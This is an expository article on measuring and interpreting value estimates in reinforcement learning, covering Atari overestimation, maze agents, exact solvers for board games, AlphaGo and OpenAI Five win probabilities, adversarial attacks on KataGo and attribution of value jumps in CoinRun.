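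Ten years later, Nagarajan and colleagues found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They compared every prediction in the completed evaluation episodes with the return that followed, and averaged the differences. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where both of van Hasselt and colleagues' agents scored 0. Returns are easy to predict when an agent never earns a reward, because they are always zero.

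Nagarajan and colleagues trained two sets of Q-values on different samples of experience, using each set to value the actions that the other chose. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and improved play in 47. But when they put the two sets in completely separate networks, the bias fell so far that the estimates were often too low, and the improvement in the overall score over Double DQN shrank from 31% to 23%. Giving the separate networks separate stores of experience reduced the estimates further and substantially harmed performance.

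### Where in an episode the errors fall

An error averaged over whole games cannot show whether an estimate was accurate at a moment a researcher has marked on the curve. In *Learning to Mix n-Step Returns*, Sharma, Raguvir J and colleagues (2017) plotted the error against the time step instead. They worked with A3C, an actor-critic method that trains its critic on several steps of actual rewards plus an estimate for the state that follows. Their two new versions combined targets of different lengths, one in fixed proportions and the other in proportions the network learned. For each agent, they calculated the squared difference between the critic's estimate and the actual discounted return at every time step, then averaged the values for each step over ten episodes.

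The critic with learned proportions had the smallest errors in every game except Kangaroo. There, the other two critics had smaller errors because their agents played no better than at random and often scored around 0, which made their returns easy to predict. The agent using the critic with learned proportions averaged 1,777 points. Unless researchers also report the scores or the spread of the returns, comparing critics by error therefore favours those whose agents score almost nothing.

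Plotting average error against the time step also combines different situations, since step 500 may come just before a reward in one episode and just after one in another. The plot can show that errors grow or shrink over a game, but not which events they accompany. Later averages also include fewer episodes, because games end at different times.

In *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018) aligned episodes by an event instead. Their agent, MERLIN, stores compressed observations in a memory and explores three-dimensional mazes of up to seven rooms. It receives 10 points for reaching a goal. The game then moves it to a random place, and it has to find the same goal again. It has 90 seconds in each maze.

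The MERLIN paper includes two plots of the agent's value estimates. The first follows a single journey back to the goal, and the estimate climbs while the goal is still out of sight. The second shows the average absolute difference between the estimate and the actual discounted return at each number of steps before arrival, using every journey to the goal that took at least 30 steps in 200 test episodes. MERLIN's errors were smaller than those of two comparison agents, one with a simpler memory and one with a large memory that it had to learn to use from rewards alone.

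The minimum length ensures that every point in the last 30 steps averages over the same journeys. Without it, the points furthest from the goal would average over only the longer journeys, and a change in the curve might reflect which journeys were included.

### What averaging over many events adds

The aligned plot is stronger evidence than the single journey because it includes every arrival that met a fixed rule, so the researchers could not pick a journey that happened to fit. Averaging the journeys also reduces the influence of unrelated events. Suppose other events in the maze move the estimate up or down by about 1 point at unpredictable times. These movements would hide a rise of 0.5 before the goal on a single curve, but averaging over 200 independent journeys would shrink the movements to about 0.07 and make the rise obvious.

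The average estimate should match the average discounted return. In these mazes γ was 0.96, so the 10 points at the goal add 2.9 to the correct value 30 steps before the agent reaches it and 6.6 ten steps before, if the agent is certain to reach it. Wayne and colleagues averaged absolute errors, which shows how far the estimates were from the returns but not whether they were too high or too low. Plotting the average estimate and the average return as separate lines would show both.

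Aligning episodes by a success also introduces a bias, however. Suppose an agent that enters a certain room reaches the goal within ten seconds seven times out of ten. A correct estimate on entering the room averages over both successes and failures. If a researcher keeps only the successes, the returns will be higher than the estimate, and a perfect critic will look too pessimistic. Researchers can avoid this bias by aligning episodes by an event that happens before the outcome is settled. In Seaquest, they could use every torpedo the agent fires, including those that miss.

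Averaging also cannot separate the event from things that accompany it every time, such as a doorway just before the goal. Wayne and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations by generating a new maze with a new goal position for each episode, so an estimate based on a memorised map or level length would not have helped.

In a further experiment, MERLIN entered a room containing eight kinds of object that it could collect for reward. At the start of each episode, the game randomly made each kind worth either 2 points or −1. MERLIN's value estimates before collecting an object were more accurate if it had already collected one of the same kind in that episode. An object's appearance did not indicate its worth in a new episode, so the improvement very probably came from what the agent had experienced since the episode began.

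### Unusual states in Amidar

All these comparisons use states that the agent reached in its own play. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to test estimates on other states. They define a state's value estimate error as the estimate minus the true value under the agent's policy, $\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$, and use the Atari game Amidar as their example. The player moves around a grid, earns a reward the first time it covers each line segment, and loses if it touches one of five enemies.

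Some states are possible in the game but do not come up when the agent follows its usual policy. A researcher can produce them by making the agent take a few random actions, or by starting it partway through a game played by a person or another agent. Witty and colleagues also wanted states that no sequence of moves could reach, so that the agent could not have seen them in training. To create these, they built Intervenidar, a version of Amidar in which the experimenter can add, remove or move enemies and fill in line segments.

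In one example, they filled in a single segment before the game began. This left the agent at least as close to completing the level as before, but it collected only about a tenth as much reward. The true value under its policy had therefore dropped sharply, although a competent player would hardly have noticed the change. If the agent's value estimate had not changed, it would have looked reasonable to anyone watching the screen but would have been far too high.

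Total reward alone cannot reveal this kind of mistake. An agent that earns nothing from a hopeless position may be playing as well as possible, in which case an estimate near zero is correct. Witty and colleagues therefore measured the error in the estimates as well as the total reward. They concluded that deep Q-networks make poor decisions in states that differ only slightly from those they normally reach. An accurate curve from ordinary play is therefore only weak evidence that the same network's estimates would be accurate in an edited game.

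### Scoring estimates against exact solutions

Replays estimate the reward the agent will get, including the effect of its mistakes. In a few board games, researchers can also calculate the reward from perfect play. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) uses this calculation to evaluate two ways of training an agent through self-play.

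AlphaZero, the established method, explores many continuations before each move and trains its value network on the final results of its games. Approximate value iteration, the simpler alternative, looks one move ahead and trains the network towards the value of the best option it finds. Both networks estimate the result for the player about to move, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

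Boige and colleagues tested them on these games:

| Game | Source of the exact values | Positions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | A solver that also gives the number of moves to the end | 1,500 from random play and 1,500 from near-perfect play |
| Hex on a 7 by 7 board | A solver that gives the winner | 445 from random play |
| F-Games, artificial game trees | Built into each tree when it is generated | 4,096 per game |

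Their first measure is the average size of the value error, $\mathbb{E}|V^*(s) - \hat V(s)|$, where $V^*$ is the value under perfect play. The second is regret, the amount that the agent's chosen move gives away:

$$\mathbb{E}[V^*(s) - (R(s,a) - \gamma V^*(s'))]$$

The minus sign before $V^*(s')$ is needed because the opponent moves next, and a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the agent. Regret is zero if the agent chooses a best move in every position tested.

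They need both measures because, as they note, a perfect value function with a constant bias would look inaccurate but still lead to perfect moves. Suppose a player can choose between a winning move, a drawing move and a losing one, none of which ends the game immediately:

| | True value | Network with a constant bias | Network with uneven errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning move | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
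| Drawing move | 0 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Losing move | −1 | −1.4 | −1 |
| Average size of error | | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Regret | | 0 | 1 |

The second network has the smaller average error but throws away a win. The first chooses correctly because its bias lowers every option by the same amount. This would not hold if one of the moves ended the game, since the agent would take that move's value from the result, without the bias. A large enough upward bias could make it pass up an immediate win.

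Approximate value iteration produced smaller value errors than AlphaZero in both Connect Four and Hex, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations for each move. Its regret was also lower in Hex, but in Connect Four it was only close to that of the strongest AlphaZero versions. In matches against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, scored from −1 for losing every game to 1 for winning every game, the simpler agent scored 0.38 in Hex, equivalent to winning 69% of games, and −0.09 in Connect Four. It lost slightly more Connect Four games than it won, despite its more accurate values, because AlphaZero could make up for poorer estimates by searching further ahead.

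Some of AlphaZero's value error may come from comparing its estimates with perfect play. It trains on the results of its own games, so its network learns to predict how often it wins from a position, given the mistakes it makes. If it wins 60% of its games from a theoretically won position and loses the rest, a correct estimate of its own results is 0.2, counting a win as 1 and a loss as -1. That is 0.8 below the perfect-play value. Approximate value iteration is meant to estimate the perfect-play value from the start.

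A second experiment by Boige and colleagues is less open to this objection. They kept AlphaZero's search and move suggestions, and replaced only its value estimates with those from approximate value iteration. Judged against the perfect solver, the agent then made fewer serious errors in both games, at every amount of search they tried. Since nothing else had changed, the new estimates must have caused the improvement.

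The simpler method never developed the runaway overestimation of a deep Q-network in 20 training runs on each of the two board games, even though it also takes a maximum over uncertain estimates. Boige and colleagues hypothesize, but have not tested, that alternating turns may prevent it, because a value that is too high for one player becomes a value that is too low for the other one move earlier. Under the assumptions of the four-action example, the bias would satisfy $B = \gamma(1.03 - B)$ and settle at about 0.5, compared with 102 for a single player.

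With an exact solver, a researcher could also check a value curve move by move. Without discounting, a game's perfect-play value, measured from the same player's side throughout, changes only when a player makes a mistake, and the solver can list every mistake. The researcher could mark the mistakes on the curve before looking at its shape. If the estimate fell at a move that was not a mistake, it would have moved away from the exact value or corrected an earlier error, even if the fall seemed to match something on the board.

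## Go and Dota 2: value shown as the chance of winning

No solver can evaluate a full game of Go or Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Researchers therefore have no exact values to compare with the agent's estimates. The plots are still easy to read because they show the agent's estimated chance of winning as a percentage.

### From value to probability

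A value is a probability when the only reward is the result of the game and the discount factor is 1. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the return from every step is either 1 or 0, and its expectation is

$$V^\pi(s) = 1 \times P(\text{win} \mid s) + 0 \times P(\text{loss} \mid s) = P(\text{win} \mid s)$$

Some programs, including those tested by Boige and colleagues, count a loss as −1. A winning chance of $p$ then gives a value of $2p - 1$, so an output of 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning. If the game allows draws, an output of 0 could mean either a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing.

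When future rewards are discounted, an agent's value estimate no longer equals its chance of winning. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report that a game takes their agent, OpenAI Five, about 20,000 steps. OpenAI raised the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during one training run. Even at 0.9997, a certain win 20,000 steps away has a discounted value of only 0.0025.

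Without discounting or intermediate rewards, the temporal-difference error before the final step is simply the change in the estimate:

$$\delta_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

A fall in a win-probability curve always means that the agent's prospects look worse than they did a step earlier, whereas a fall in the value curve for an Atari game could mean that the agent had just collected a reward.

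### Estimates before and after search

Go programs usually produce two estimates for each position. The first is the value network's raw output for the board. The second comes from a tree search, which tries out continuations, evaluates the resulting positions with the same network, and averages the results. Each continuation it tries is called a visit. The search makes more visits to moves that have turned out well so far and to moves that are likely under the policy, a second output of the network.

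The raw estimate and the search average can differ widely. Suppose a network's raw estimate for a position is 70%, but the opponent has one strong reply that would reduce it to 10%, while every other reply leaves it at 70%. For the same position and network, the average depends on how often the search visits the strong reply. If the policy rates that reply as unlikely and only 2 of 100 visits go to it, the average is 68.8%. If the search finds that the reply is strong and gives it 90 visits, the average is 16%.

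Anyone plotting such a curve therefore needs to record which number it shows and how many visits the program made. Published figures can be unclear on this. The American Go E-Journal (2016) reported that DeepMind's published commentaries on the 2016 match between its Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol include the program's real-time assessments. For the fifth game, DeepMind's *Challenge Match* gives AlphaGo a "win rate" of 56% after White's 26th move, but "win rate" could describe either estimate.

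### Calibration and drift

An agent's estimates are calibrated if they match how often it wins, so that it wins 70% of the time from positions it rates at 70%. To check this, a researcher sorts the estimates from many games into bands and counts the wins in each band. All the positions from one game share one result, so the number of games matters much more than the number of positions. With 100 independent games at 70%, the standard error of the win rate is 4.6 percentage points, which is too large to tell 70% from 65%.

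A calibrated estimate can still be useless. Between two equal players, a network that output 50% at every step would be perfectly calibrated.

If the estimate is correct given everything that has happened so far, it also has no predictable drift. Writing $p_t$ for the win probability and $h_t$ for the history of the game up to step $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid h_t] = p_t$$

The chance of winning now is the average of the chances after each possible next move, weighted by how likely each move is. This is the Bellman relation without discounting or intermediate rewards, and mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Suppose the agent's chance is 60% and the opponent is about to move. A third of the time the opponent makes a weak move that raises the agent's chance to 80%, and otherwise the chance falls to 50%. The average is still 60%. If someone could tell from the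 position that the estimate would be 70% ten moves later, it should already be 70%.

Sorting estimates into bands can miss a violation of this rule. Suppose a network rates two equally common openings at 60%, but the agent wins 70% of games after one and 50% after the other. The 60% band passes the check because the agent wins 60% of these games overall. But every curve ends at 100% or 0%, so the curves that begin with the better opening rise by ten points on average, and the others fall by ten.

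This lets researchers test how a network responds to a named event without a solver or a simulator. Across both won and lost games, they average the change in the estimate from just after each instance of the event to the end of the game. If the estimates after the event are right on average, the result is close to zero. If the estimate usually keeps falling, it was too high after the event. The test doesn't show which feature of the event the network responded to.

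### Lost games with a high peak

A calibrated curve can rise to 90% and still end in a loss, but the no-drift property limits how often this happens. In a game between equal players, the estimate starts at 50%. If it moves in small steps, every won game passes through 90% on the way to 100%. Suppose we stop following each game when the estimate first reaches 90%, or at the end if it never does.

With no drift, the average estimate at the stopping point is still 50%. The games that never reached 90% are all losses, with a final estimate of 0%. If $q$ is the share of games that reached 90%, then $0.9q = 0.5$, so $q$ is about 0.556. The agent loses a tenth of the games that reached 90%, or about 5.6% of all games. It loses half of all games, so one lost game in nine had a peak of at least 90%.

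One in nine is an upper limit. If the estimate jumps, some wins will go straight from 80% to 100% without stopping at 90%, and some games will first pass 90% at a higher figure, from which the agent loses less often. For a starting estimate $p_0$ and a peak $m$, the largest possible share of lost games is

$$\frac{p_0(1-m)}{m(1-p_0)}$$

| Estimate reached during the game | Lost games, even match | Lost games, agent starts at 80% |
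|---|---|---|
| 70% | Up to 43% | All |
| 80% | Up to 25% | All |
| 90% | Up to 11% | Up to 44% |
| 95% | Up to 5% | Up to 21% |
| 99% | Up to 1% | Up to 4% |

A dramatic reversal alone is therefore not evidence that the estimate was wrong, especially when the agent was the favourite. Someone who searches 20 lost games between equal players for the most striking curve could expect to find one that peaked at 95%.

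### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo won the first three and Lee won the fourth. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), the match report by DeepMind's chief executive, describes AlphaGo holding a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. Lee, playing White, then played move 78, which commentators called brilliant, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

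Hassabis also described the program's estimates on Twitter. NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes him as saying that the value network's output "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87". He gave no figure for the position before Lee's move 78, so his account doesn't show whether that move lowered the estimate.

The loss is weak evidence about AlphaGo's calibration. Between equal players, even a well-calibrated agent could have estimated its chance of winning at 70% or more at some point in up to 43% of the games it lost. The delay before the estimate fell is more informative. It fell eight moves after AlphaGo's mistake, when each player had made four moves, counting the mistake.

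How wrong the 70% was depends on which move lost the game. Michael Redmond, a professional player who commentated on the match, concluded that move 78 did not work (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) later supported him, claiming that the review service's own version of the Go program KataGo would keep a comfortable lead after Lee's move. If Redmond and AI Sensei are right, a high estimate was reasonable when Lee played move 78, and it should have fallen as soon as AlphaGo replied.

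A common explanation for AlphaGo's failure is that its policy rated Lee's move as very unlikely. Google DeepMind gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. A commenter in the Go forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* argued that the search would therefore have rarely visited it beforehand. This could explain why AlphaGo was unprepared at move 78, but not why its estimate stayed high until move 87, because the stone was on the board after move 78 and was part of the value network's input.

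It is also unclear what made the estimate fall at move 87. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* lists the move among AlphaGo's bad ones because it was a threat that Lee could easily refute. The move may have lowered the estimate, or AlphaGo may have played it because the estimate was already low. Mile Gu, an academic quoted by 9to5Google, favoured the second explanation. He argued that a program that maximises its chance of winning will gamble when every reasonable move looks like losing, and choose moves that work only if the opponent misses the right answer. The estimates immediately before and after move 87 would help show which came first.

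### A separate output in Dota 2

OpenAI Five is an actor-critic agent whose critic estimates discounted future reward rather than the chance of winning. Berner and colleagues rewarded the agent for collecting resources and killing opponents as well as for winning, and subtracted the opposing team's rewards. In late June 2018, according to OpenAI (2018), the team added a separate output for the chance of winning, a small network that takes the agent's memory of the game so far as its input.

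The team trained Five on 30-second segments, and only the last segment of a game contained the result. Berner and colleagues explain that the target for every step in that segment was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In every other segment, the target was the network's own estimate at the end of the segment, so if that estimate was 80%, the target for every step was 80%.

Information about the result therefore spreads backwards one segment at a time, through about 90 segments in a typical 45-minute game, much as value spread from the goal in Jueng's grid. The method should also reduce predictable drift, since training moves each estimate towards the ones that usually follow it. Berner and colleagues reported that it trained these outputs "to a degree of calibration and accuracy", but gave no figures with that description.

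They also trained outputs to predict whether each of the five characters, called heroes, would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. They discounted these predictions over a two-minute horizon and warned that the outputs are not calibrated probabilities. Because of the discounting, an event certain to happen in two minutes gets an output of only 0.37.

#### The annotated curve

In April 2019 Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Berner and colleagues plotted the estimated win probability throughout the first game and marked two events. At about five minutes, OG killed three of Five's heroes in quick succession, and the estimate fell. At about 18 minutes, Five killed three of OG's heroes, regrouped in the middle of the map and advanced, and the estimate reached 95%.

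Killing a hero reduces the number of players able to fight, and the advance that followed also changed their positions. The curve doesn't show how much each change affected the estimate. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at each step rather than an image, so researchers could change one and recompute the estimate. But the agent's memory would still reflect the original game, so they would have to replay the preceding steps with the same change.

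The researchers also ran this game through successive versions of Rerun, a second agent they trained from scratch. Even an early version with little skill gave estimates that partly tracked which team was ahead, and later versions converged on the original agent's curve. This agreement shows that the curve was not specific to one training run. It is weaker evidence that the estimates were accurate, because both agents learned from self-play with the same kind of network and could share the same errors.

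#### Forecasts from the choice of heroes

Before a normal game of Dota 2, the teams take turns choosing heroes. OpenAI used the win-probability output to help Five choose, computing the estimate at the start of a game for each of 11 million possible line-ups. Five chose heroes this way in a public match against strong players in August 2018 and posted its predictions in the game's chat, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI's bot handily beat a team of professional Dota players* reported.

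| Game | Estimate before play | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Five won in under 22 minutes |
| 2 | 76.2% | Five won in under 25 minutes |
| 3, with Five's heroes chosen by the audience | 2.9% | Five lost after almost 36 minutes |

The first forecast surprised human observers, who considered the line-ups about even. If all three forecast probabilities were correct, the chance of these exact results was 70%, compared with 12.5% if every game had been a coin toss. This suggests that the estimates contained information about the line-ups, but three games are far too few to test calibration. For example, forecasts of 99%, 99% and 1% would have matched the results even better.

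In the third game the estimate rose to 17% before Five lost, which is unsurprising even for a perfectly calibrated estimate. By the argument used for the 90% peaks, up to about one in six games that start at 2.9% will reach 17%, and Five should still lose 83% of those.

### Whose play the number assumes

In a two-player game, the value depends on the opponent's policy as well as the agent's. If the agent plays $\pi$ and the opponent plays $\mu$, the win probability is

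$$V^{\pi,\mu}(s) = P(\text{win} \mid s, \pi, \mu)$$

An agent trained by self-play learns to estimate $V^{\pi,\pi}$, its chance of winning against a copy of itself. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. When an agent plays a copy of itself, one side wins whenever the other loses, so correct estimates for the two sides add to 100%, and opening estimates average 50%.

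OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 online games against the public in April 2019. Human players abandoned 3,140 of those games, but it still won 99.0% of the rest. A win estimate that is perfectly calibrated in self-play would be much too low against opponents like these.

Against stronger opponents, the error should go the other way. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that Five lost to professional teams in games of 51 and 45 minutes, after having a good chance of winning for the first 20–35 minutes of both. A curve would show this pattern if the professionals were better than Five's copies late in the game. Two such losses could also occur if the estimate were calibrated, so detecting a real drift would require many more games against professionals.

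Even the estimate for a line-up depends on who will play the heroes. Five gave a low value to the hero Earthshaker, which Berner and colleagues attributed to Five's difficulty with the geometry of one of Earthshaker's abilities. A low estimate for a team with Earthshaker may therefore be correct when Five plays the team but wrong when humans do. In the 2019 match, OG chose Riki, another hero that humans and Five play very differently.

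For that match, the drafting program assumed that both teams would choose the best remaining hero by Five's estimates. After OG's first choice, its estimate of Five's chances rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. OG's next two choices raised it further, and it stayed constant over their last two, which the program rated as best. The estimate can rise only when the opponent makes a choice that the program rates as a mistake. Against people who choose differently, it will therefore tend to drift upwards, because the no-drift property holds only if the players behave as the program assumes.

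David Silver, a DeepMind researcher, explained that the later program AlphaGo Zero used search to improve its self-play, then trained the next policy and value network on the results. The network produces its raw value estimate without search, but the estimate predicts results between players that search before every move. If a researcher turns off the search and lets the network choose moves directly, the estimate no longer describes the program's own play.

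### Near-certain wins that KataGo lost

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's value output learns to predict whether it will win its self-play games. The adversary learned by playing against KataGo, and could query its network during training. The adversary's training revealed that KataGo badly misjudges certain large, ring-shaped groups of its own stones that the opponent is about to capture.

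The adversary does not play Go well in general, and loses to human amateurs. KataGo lost to it at every level of search that the researchers tried:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Games KataGo lost |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimated that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. More search reduces the problem, but ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, which is too slow to be practical.

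In these games KataGo typically gave itself a winning chance of over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture, and in some games it swung wildly first. A calibrated estimate could occasionally fail like this, but KataGo lost 1,007 of the 1,052 games it played with 4,096 visits. If its estimate had been calibrated and had passed 99% in all of them, it would have lost about ten.

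Wang, Gleave and colleagues also measured the error at each stage of the game using cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the program's estimated probability of the actual result. When the program loses, an estimated 50% chance of winning gives an error of 0.69 and an estimated 99% chance gives 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the average. In the games that KataGo lost, its error was high for most of the game and came close to its usual level in self-play only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

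The estimates also violate the no-drift property. An observer who recognised the pattern could predict that KataGo's estimate would fall, even while it was above 99%. A calibration check on ordinary games would be unlikely to reveal this, because such positions are out of distribution for KataGo's self-play.

The adversary's own estimates for the same games changed more slowly and were less confident. It had trained on games against KataGo, so its estimates were for games between the two of them, whereas KataGo's were for games between two copies of itself. In some of these positions, an estimate of 99% might be correct for self-play, if the other copy also missed the capture. Researchers could test this by playing out saved positions, first with KataGo on both sides and then with the adversary as its opponent.

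Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for the source of the error inside the network by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, which was enough to break the ring. The network's activity was similar in both positions up to layer 25 but differed strongly in a few parts of layer 26. Because only one stone had changed, other features of the game, such as the number of moves played, could not explain the difference. They did not compare the win estimates, so the result suggests where the network processes the pattern but does not measure its effect on the curve.

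Other Go programs have the same weakness. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each with 100,000 visits. Comparing two Go programs' estimates is not a reliable check, because both may be wrong about the same positions.

#### What the defences achieved

An earlier adversary had beaten a version of KataGo that played without search by getting it to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A hard-coded rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this adversary, which then lost all 1,000 test games. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected program, and this one exploited the ring-shaped groups.

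In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions of this kind. The new adversary's results gradually declined. By May 2023 it won none of 50 games against a KataGo network with 32 visits per move, and 119 of 2,050 when KataGo searched less.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the improved networks. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games with 100,000 visits, still by exploiting the same kind of group in a slightly different way. KataGo's extra training had corrected its play against one fixed opponent without removing the underlying weakness. However, the adversary now needed more computing power for each gain in its win rate than it had against the original network. The researchers thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make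 KataGo impractical to attack.

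## CoinRun: tracing jumps in the value to objects on the screen

A win-probability curve for Go or Dota 2 shows when the estimate moved, but not which part of the position moved it. In 2020, researchers addressed this in CoinRun, a simple platform game, by calculating how much each object on the screen raised or lowered the value estimate in each frame. They displayed the results beside the value curve.

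### One reward per level

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun to test how well agents play levels they did not see in training. A program randomly generates a practically unlimited supply of levels. The agent starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right while avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava, all of which kill it on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin, and the level ends when the agent collects it, dies or has played 1,000 steps.

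The 2020 team trained their agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps. At each step, its network receives one 64 by 64 pixel colour image and outputs a value estimate, along with a probability for each of nine actions. The network has no memory of earlier images, so the game draws two small squares in the top-left corner whose shades show how fast the agent is moving horizontally and vertically.

With a single reward, the value is close to the chance of finishing the level. If the coin counts as 1 and the agent reaches it after $K$ steps, then

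$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^K \times \mathbf{1}_{\text{coin}} \mid s]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{coin}}$ is 1 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 if it does not. The team used a discount factor of 0.999, as Cobbe and colleagues had done because a good agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. An agent certain to succeed would have a value of 95% when it is 50 steps from the coin, but only 61% when it is 500 steps away. An estimate of 95% could also mean a 97% chance of reaching a coin 20 steps away.

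If nothing unexpected happens, discounting makes the value rise by about a thousandth of its size at each step. A jump of several percentage points in one step therefore needs another explanation.

### Dividing the estimate among objects

The network begins with five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Each filter's output is a channel, and its activation at a position shows how strongly the filter responds there. The team chose the third layer, which has 32 channels, because its features were much easier to interpret than those of the other layers. Their method has five steps:

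1. Pass a frame through the network and record the activations in this layer.
2. Calculate how much each activation contributes to the value estimate.
3. Repeat this for a few thousand frames, and group channels that tend to contribute together into a small number of features.
4. Find the pieces of screen where each feature is strongest, and name the feature by hand.
5. Colour each frame to show where each feature raises or lowers the estimate, and display it with the network's outputs.

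The second step uses integrated gradients because a simpler method, multiplying each activation by the slope of the value output, fails when the output has levelled off. The slope is how much the output changes when the activation changes slightly. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an activation of 2 the slope is zero, so the simpler method gives the activation no credit, although it has raised the output by 1.

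Integrated gradients instead average the slope while all the activations grow together from zero to their actual levels. In the example, the average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. If $a$ stands for all the activations in the layer and $F$ for the rest of the network, the contribution of activation $a_i$ is

$$a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

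The contributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$, the value estimate minus what the network would output if every activation in the layer were zero. They are often concentrated in a few combinations of position and channel. In one frame, ten combinations made up more than 80% of the sum of the contributions' absolute values.

The third step uses non-negative matrix factorisation. The researchers arrange the contributions in a large table $M$, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. They then look for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

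$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ describes a feature by how much of each channel it contains, and $W$ gives the strength of each feature at each position. Neither $H$ nor $W$ may contain negative numbers, so features cannot cancel each other out. Because contributions can be negative, the team put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. With four features, they obtained one for buzzsaws, one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for the agent or enemies moving right.

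Some contributions had the wrong sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature raised the estimate at one position and lowered it at the next. The team's best guess was that this happened because some things usually appear together. For example, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the estimate should rise by 2 points when they come into view, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Either way, the value curve would be the same in ordinary levels, and the estimates would differ only if the coin and the wall appeared separately.

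### Searching for suspect moments

The team used generalised advantage estimation to find frames where the value estimate might be wrong. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduced this method to measure how much better an action turned out than the agent's usual play. PPO commonly uses it in training to make actions with good results more likely.

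The temporal-difference error compares the current estimate with what happened one step later. The comparison can also wait $k$ steps, using the actual rewards up to that point and the estimate for the state that follows:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \Big(\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \gamma^l r_{t+l}\Big) + \gamma^k \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

This equals the sum of the next $k$ temporal-difference errors, discounted by γ for each step, because the estimates in between cancel out. Schulman and colleagues take a weighted average over every possible $k$. Each comparison gets λ times the weight of the one before it, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The average simplifies to

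$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

With λ at 0, this is the temporal-difference error. With λ at 1, it is the actual return minus the estimate, which does not rely on later estimates but varies a lot between episodes. The CoinRun team kept their training settings of γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, so each temporal-difference error counts about 5% less than the one before it, and an error 13 steps ahead counts about half as much as the current one.

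The table shows how this affects a jump from 95% to 98%, assuming no other errors. All figures are in percentage points.

| | Error one step before the jump | Error at the jump | Advantage estimate one step before | Advantage estimate at the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate stays up | +2.9 | 0 | +2.9 | 0 |
| The estimate returns to 95% on the next step | +2.9 | −3.1 | About 0 | −3.1 |

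When a rise in the value estimate is justified, the step that led to it has a large advantage estimate. If the rise was a one-step mistake, the two errors almost cancel in that step's advantage estimate, and the mistaken frame has the large one instead.

A large value can also have a cause other than a mistake, such as an unlucky random action. The search is poor at finding long-lasting mistakes. When KataGo rated its chances of winning above 99% for most of a game and then collapsed, almost all of the error came at the collapse. With the CoinRun settings, an error 100 steps ahead counts for only 0.5% of its size, so the search would flag the last few dozen steps but not the long stretch before them.

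### Two one-step errors

In a couple of the frames with extreme values, the team found that the network had responded to an object that was not there. In one, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. The coin feature was responding to a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall. For an agent certain to succeed, this rise would correspond to the coin suddenly moving from 51 steps away to 20.

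In the other frame, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for one step. The buzzsaw feature responded to the agent, which was grey-blue in that level and was crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the agent's image had the larger effect.

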